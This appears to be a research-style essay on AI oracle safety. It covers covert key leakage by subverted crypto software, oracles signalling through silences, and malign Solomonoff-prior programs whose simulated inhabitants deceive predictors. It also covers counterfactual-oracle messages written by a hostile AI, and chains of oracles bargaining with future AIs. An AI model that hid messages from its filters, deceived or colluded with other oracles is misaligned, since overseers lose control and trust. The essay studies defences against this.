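*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) describes an attacker who secretly replaces people's encryption software. The new software has access to each user's key and is designed to leak it through the encrypted messages, which recipients can still decrypt normally. Many encryption methods start each message with a random number, often 128 bits long. The altered software can replace this number with an encrypted copy of the user's key, and only the attacker can tell the difference.

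Their more general attack doesn't need a visible random number. The software picks its random bits so that a function of the ciphertext, known only to the attacker, gives the next bit of the key. A 128-bit key leaks over 128 messages, and users can't detect the bias even if they know their own keys. Seven random bits per message are enough for the attack. An oracle with a choice of proofs could do the same by rewriting a proof until a secret function of its text gave the right bit.

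Bellare and colleagues blame this on "the danger of choice" and prove that removing the choice stops the leak. An encryption scheme has *unique ciphertexts* if, for any key, message, accompanying data and state of the decryption program, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. If a scheme has this property and the altered software's ciphertexts decrypt correctly, they must be the same as the honest software's, so the attacker's advantage in telling them apart is exactly zero.

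Making the honest software deterministic, so that it always produces the same ciphertext in the same situation, isn't enough. Altered software could still use any other ciphertext that the decryption program accepts for the same message. Similarly, an oracle penalized for length scores highest with the shortest proof, but the checker also accepts longer ones. The stronger form of Gurkenglas's certificate makes the checker reject every proof but one, as the theorem requires.

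The theorem also depends on how the model treats failures. Encryption software may reject a message, but whether it does so can depend only on the lengths of earlier messages and the data sent with them, so it can't use a rejection to reveal a bit of the key. Bellare and colleagues also exclude timing, though they note that software could leak a key by "stuttering" its output. Failures and timing are the two signals still available to an oracle with a unique answer, and the theorem rules out both by assumption.

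Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, proved a parallel result for digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. They showed that altered software can leak the key in many signature schemes, even if each signature uses only one random bit. With *unique signatures*, each message has only one valid signature under an honestly generated key. An attacker then can't forge signatures, even after choosing which messages the altered software signs, provided that, for every message, the software almost always produces a valid signature.

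The result no longer holds if that condition is relaxed slightly. The altered software could work normally except on one secret trigger message, for which it outputs the key. Users would almost never find the trigger by chance, but the attacker could send it. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering had made this kind of objection to the encryption theorem in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015), arguing that an apparently harmless assumption severely limits the attacker. Ateniese and colleagues could still prove security under the weaker condition if the attacker sees signatures only on random messages.

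Ateniese and colleagues also designed a filter, called a *reverse firewall*, that protects some signature schemes against any alteration of the signing software. It checks each signature and releases a random valid one in its place. If it receives an invalid signature, it shuts down permanently. They proved that no such firewall can keep the scheme both usable and secure without this shutdown rule, because the software could reveal the key one bit at a time by choosing whether each signature is valid.

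The parallel between an oracle and signing software is exact if the filter accepts only one answer, the oracle always supplies it and the response time is fixed. A hostile oracle and an honest one then produce identical records, however many questions people ask. Honest signing software can sign any message, so a failure is good evidence that something is wrong. But even an honest oracle will fail on some theorems, because they are too hard or have no proof.

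### Putting a limit on silence

If the operators stopped permanently at the first silence, an oracle could convey much less by staying silent. Over 1,000 questions, it could vary only where that silence occurs, if it occurs at all. That leaves 1,001 possible records, or about 10 bits instead of 1,000. The table compares this rule with more lenient ones and shows how often an honest oracle that fails on 1% of questions would get through all 1,000.

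| Rule | Most that silence can convey over 1,000 questions | Chance that an honest oracle finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first silence | 10 bits | 0.004% |
| Stop at the tenth | 78 bits | 46% |
| Stop at the hundredth | 465 bits | Nearly 100% |
| Never stop | 1,000 bits | 100% |

The commenter on Fischer's post similarly proposed scrapping every oracle that doesn't answer and training a new one, presumably with different goals, but worried that the new oracles might cooperate with the scrapped ones in a long-term plan to take control and reward them all. Each replacement also adds another 10 bits under the strictest rule, so operators would need to limit replacements too.

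The operators should also fix the list of questions in advance. If they choose each question after seeing which earlier ones the oracle answered, its silences influence what they ask next. A fixed list prevents the oracle from obtaining extra questions or easier conditions, though it doesn't reduce the number of bits. For the same reason, the operators should decide in advance not to repeat a question or raise c.

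The filter could also release proofs in groups of ten, and only when all ten are acceptable. Over 1,000 questions, the oracle could then convey 100 bits instead of 1,000. With the same 1% failure rate, people would receive about 904 proofs on average instead of 990. Larger groups would let the oracle convey less, but more proofs would be lost to honest failures.

Fischer's point about coordination suggests that operators could catch false silences by mixing in questions they can already answer. If a tenth of the questions are tests and the oracle can't tell which, ten false silences have a 65% chance of including at least one on a test question. However, if the filter also requires a minimality certificate, a known proof isn't enough to show that the oracle is lying, because the oracle may have found the proof but not the certificate. The operators would need to already have both for each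 test question, which for now limits the tests to very small theorems.

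## Can the one permitted answer be harmful?

Even when a hostile oracle has to give the same answer as an honest one, that answer may be harmful. Using an honest oracle instead wouldn't help, because the question determines the answer.

For example, suppose somebody's public encryption key is N, the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. Anyone who learns the primes can read that person's messages. The operators ask for the shortest proof that N is not prime. One proof gives a factor, which takes about 1,024 bits. Another uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For this N the remainder will almost certainly be something else, which proves that N is not prime without revealing a factor.

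If Fermat's theorem is in the library and the checker can do the arithmetic itself, the harmless proof is much shorter than one that gives a factor. If the checker needs every step of the arithmetic written out, giving a factor is probably shorter, so the only permitted answer would break the encryption. The operators determine which proof is shorter when they set up the checker, perhaps without realizing it.

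### Proofs that contain programs

Gurkenglas raised a more general worry in a one-line addition to the entry about capped probabilities. Some theorems might have only harmful proofs, because of the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a statement is a specification and a proof is a program that meets it.

| Statement | What a proof contains |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A and a proof of B |
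| A or B | A proof of one of them, and a label showing which |
| If A, then B | A program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| For every x, P(x) | A program that turns any x into a proof of P(x) |
| There is an x such that P(x) | A particular x, and a proof of P(x) |

A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that swaps the two parts of a pair. A proof that every list of numbers can be put in ascending order contains a program that sorts lists. The table describes *constructive* proofs, which supply every object whose existence they prove.

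A constructive proof of the theorem "there is a program that meets specification S" consists of a program and a proof that it meets S, so anyone who receives the proof also receives the program. Shortest-first order selects the pair with the smallest combined length, so a 900-bit program with a 1,000-bit proof would come before a 300-bit program with a 5,000-bit proof. This favours programs that are easy to verify, but the verification covers only S.

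Gurkenglas hoped to ask, among other things, whether an AI with a certain safety property exists. If people describe the property badly, every program that fits the description may be dangerous. Suppose S requires an AI that wins 99% of a set of negotiations without ever making a false statement. If the only programs that can do this mislead people with true statements, every constructive proof would contain a manipulative program. Choosing the shortest proof or a random one would not help, and neither would capping probabilities, because a cap limits harm only relative to a random acceptable answer.

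Some existence proofs contain no usable program. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can easily prove that some program prints 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, because either "print 1" or "print 0" must work. That proof isn't constructive, because it doesn't identify which one works. Even a constructive proof can contain a program that is too slow to be useful. For example, adding "try every possible divisor" to the Fermat argument makes it a constructive proof that N has a factor, but the resulting program might need about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

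Operators who only want to know whether a suitable program exists can have the checker delete the proof and report "yes". If they want the program itself, they have to decide whether it is safe to run. The fact that it is the only permitted answer is no evidence that it is safe.

### The shortest program that predicts a sequence

Suppose the operators record a long sequence of bits, such as a camera's output, and ask the oracle for the shortest program that prints the sequence and then continues it. They plan to use the continuation as a forecast.

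The theory behind this is the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes it as giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and each string the total weight of the programs that print it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it more generally as a weighted sum of probability distributions σᵢ,

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · σᵢ(x), where wᵢ = 2^−K(i),

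and K(i) is the length of the shortest description of the number i. With enough observations, this mixture predicts any sequence from a computable source accurately.

Asking for a single program gives up much of that guarantee. Suppose every program makes definite predictions and the right one is 20 bits long. If people follow the weighted majority of the programs that still fit, they will make at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight and the right program always keeps its weight of 2⁻²⁰. If they instead follow the shortest program that still fits, each mistake may eliminate only one program, so they could make about a million mistakes. Neither limit rules out a mistake on a particular prediction, such as one on which people base an important decision.

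Christiano argued that the mistakes might not be innocent.

1. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, is an example.
2. If the program runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve in that universe and take control of most of it.
3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They realise that their universe will carry weight with anyone, anywhere, who makes predictions by looking for short programs.
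4. They simulate worlds where somebody does this to make an important decision. They then write correct predictions in a place that a short program would read, such as one particular cell.
5. When the decision comes, they write a false prediction that serves their own aims.

The oracle has no part in this plan. If the shortest program that fits the camera's output simulates such a universe and reads that cell, an honest oracle has to supply that program.

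*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. The program only has to describe a universe whose inhabitants plan the hostile turn themselves, so it doesn't need an extra instruction that would make it longer.

The post estimates that the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading a cell would take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The data that people feed into an important prediction would contain at least a million bytes. The inhabitants can also gain another 30 to 40 bits over a predictor that tries to do well everywhere. They do this by caring only about the one world in a million to a billion whose programming language describes their universe briefly, and about the one decision in a thousand that matters.

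Different civilisations might want different things, so their influence might cancel out in the mixture. This can't happen when people ask for the shortest program alone, because at most one program makes the prediction. If a program containing agents is one bit shorter than an honest program, it has two thirds of their combined weight in the mixture, but shortest-first order always selects it. The agents have no influence on the prediction if the honest program is one bit shorter instead.

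### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen argued that the inhabitants could not carry out step 4. He pictured the program as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, which does its calculations on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, where they can't see what the machine outputs, so they can't know which part of their universe to control. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That gives about 10³⁸ (3⁸⁰) possibilities, and intelligence would not help the inhabitants guess the right one.

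Christiano replied that the inhabitants could bet on many possibilities at once by encoding their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in the universe and in a quadrillion cameras. They only need to be right more often than a rule that happens to read one ordinary camera on Earth, and such a rule would itself be very complicated.

Cohen answered that the inhabitants must also pick out that camera to imitate it, so both sides need bits for this. In his view, their real competitor is a program that directly selects data that matters to important decisions and then predicts it honestly. He estimated how many bits each approach would need and gave a range for where his estimate might move after an hour's thought.

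| What the program must provide | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A universe where agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| No output before they emerge | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| Good guesses about how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| A decision to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| A decision to deceive later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits | |
| A direct program that selects important data | 30 bits | 18–100 |

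The difference of 66 bits would give the direct program about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight. Cohen later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

Christiano objected to the comparison. A direct program has to search possible worlds for important predictions, but a similar program could search for a conspicuous pattern that only agents would build, which he thought would be easier to describe. That description would replace the first three rows of the table and most of the fourth. If it took 24 bits, the agents would need about 29 bits in total, slightly fewer than the direct program's 30.

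A change of a few bits can therefore reverse the result, and Cohen's ranges are much wider than a few bits. The low ends of his five ranges for the agents add up to 47 bits, well below the 100 bits at the top of his range for the direct program. Christiano's scenario is hard to rule out, but these guesses are no reason to think it likely. Christiano was mainly unsure whether advanced civilisations would bother.

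### Would a time limit help?

Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps. Operators could exclude almost any such program by asking for the shortest program that prints the data within, say, a trillion steps. A softer version, the speed prior, penalises programs for running time as well as length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program could still be harmful. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search briefly for another program and run it, and the search may not have time to find one that is itself fast. Any computation that program doesn't need for the problem could then serve some other goal.

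*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* presents Cohen's design for an AI with no incentive to seek power outside a sealed room. He offered prizes for comments, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. Cohen replaced the design's prior twice. The published version relies on an assumption, which he tested empirically, about how much memory different models of the world need. Christiano thought it plausible that the computationally simplest model of the room would be an ordinary physical one. Cohen replied that he didn't rely on this, although it was the intuition behind one of his original assumptions.

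The operators could also choose the programming language at random, so that agents elsewhere wouldn't know which version of the prior to target. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests deriving the choice from precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. This might remove the 20 to 30 bits the agents gain by specialising in one language.

A reviewer of that post thought such repairs missed the point, because the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose theories refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI might reason that the simplest explanation of what it sees is that somebody is simulating it, and then try to please the simulators. Another commenter found this unlike human reasoning, and couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in such an argument. The reviewer's scenario needs an AI that reasons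 about other universes while it makes predictions. A program with a strict limit on both length and running time can do little of this reasoning, so the operators have more reason to worry about a program that has memorised the test data.

### Messages from a future that never happens

The one correct answer to a third kind of question may be a text that a hostile AI would have written. The user cousin_it proposed in *Contest* that people should promise to write a message to their past selves if an erasure hides the oracle's answer. They would wait a week and then describe whatever would have been most useful to know, such as lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The oracle has to predict that message.

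cousin_it also pointed out the danger. If a hostile AI takes over during that week, it can write the message itself. An oracle that predicts it correctly then passes the text to people in a world where the takeover hasn't happened. The same applies to the entry that asked for next month's best forum posts on AI safety. When someone asked whether another AI might have written some of those posts to manipulate readers, the entrant suggested using a research team's private forum.

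Asking for a unique answer can make this worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI takes over and writes a message it would always choose, and that otherwise people write one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely messages. Each human message has a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰, so the hostile message is by far the most likely. Operators who ask for the single most probable message get the hostile one every time, while those who ask for a message drawn at random from the oracle's forecast get it once in 10,000 tries.

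Wei Dai noted that the hostile AI must be willing to give something up in its own world to gain something in a world where the erasure didn't occur. This resembles *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for money, and on heads it gives a larger sum to anyone who would have paid on tails. An AI that refuses such trades has no reason to write the message. cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles with long answers at all, which Wei Dai thought too categorical.

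Armstrong followed up with an analysis of how such messages could travel further back. Suppose a hostile AI will appear on day 30, and each day people ask a new oracle for a forecast two days ahead. The AI will control whatever the oracle of day 29 is forecasting, so it can offer to make that forecast come true. In return, the forecast must contain a message that leads people to build the AI on day 29. The oracle of day 28 can then make the same bargain with the AI of day 29, and so on back to day 1. The chain works only if the forecasts overlap in time and a hostile AI would have appeared anyway. (Two oracles that cooperate directly could create one without waiting for the future.)

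Armstrong found no clean solution, but several ways to reduce the risk. If no forecast extends past a certain date, nothing after that date can reach the oracles before it. Forecasts of only a few minutes would give the AI very little time to take control. The operators could also reward an oracle only if erasures hide both its own answer and those of all the oracles that publish during its forecast. With five such oracles, and a one in a thousand chance of erasure for each answer, all six answers would be hidden once in 10¹⁸ episodes. In the contest thread, cousin_it suggested a less demanding rule, under which the operators stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides an N-day forecast, and compensate clients from an insurance fund. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI can still send its message back a single step.

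Armstrong preferred to give the oracle a steady stream of rewards over the whole forecast, with early rewards counting for much more than late ones. The operators would cancel all of them if they had to shut the oracle down. If each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, an AI that takes over after ten days can influence only about 0.1% of the total. An oracle that helped this AI would risk the other 99.9%, so even a small chance of shutdown should deter it.

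### A question about unread messages

Gurkenglas proposed the differentially private count described earlier to address this danger. Nobody reads the 100 predicted messages, and a program reports only a noisy count of, say, how many sound panicked. Ten hostile messages can then multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. If ten honest messages in their place would have led people to a disastrous decision 1% of the time, the hostile ones can raise that to at most 1.105%. Someone who instead reads one of the 100 messages at random has a 10% chance of reading the hostile AI's words.

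To achieve this, the program can make each step away from the true count 1.01 times less likely than the one before. The average error is then about 100, on a count that can only range from 0 to 100. Gurkenglas also considered allowing the hostile messages one bit of influence, a factor of 2 in total. The table shows the average error for different batches.

| Messages in the batch | Hostile messages | Largest total factor | Average error in the count |
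|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.105 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

A larger batch helps only if the share of hostile messages is below 10%, because at 10% the error grows with the batch. The operators have to guess that share before they choose the noise.

A critic in the thread objected that counting panicked messages was not very useful and that the rule would exclude most interesting questions. Gurkenglas suggested collecting stock prices instead and looking for a trading strategy that makes money even if some of the prices are false. A median is robust in this way. If ten of 100 price forecasts are false, the median still falls between the 40th and 51st of the 90 honest ones. But traders who assume fewer hostile messages can trade more aggressively, and Gurkenglas joked that whoever was willing to assume the fewest would win the market.

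### When a unique answer is enough

The safest use of a unique proof is to establish a fact about something people already have. Suppose engineers want to know whether a traffic-light controller can ever show green in both directions. A proof that it can't gives them no new program to run, and the checker can delete the proof and report only that the theorem is true. The operators can consider both possible reports before they ask, and drop the question if either would be dangerous. For example, they might not want to confirm that a widely used encryption method has a fast attack, even if the attack stays hidden.

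Another suggestion in *Contest* was to use an oracle for problems where the answer is easy to check and no person will ever see it, such as guessing the forgotten passwords of bitcoin wallets. A program would copy each guess straight into the wallet, and owners would pay a share of the money they recover. A wallet with one password has one correct answer. But the entrant noted that the oracle might have to reconstruct the owner's psychology to find it, which could require access to the whole internet.
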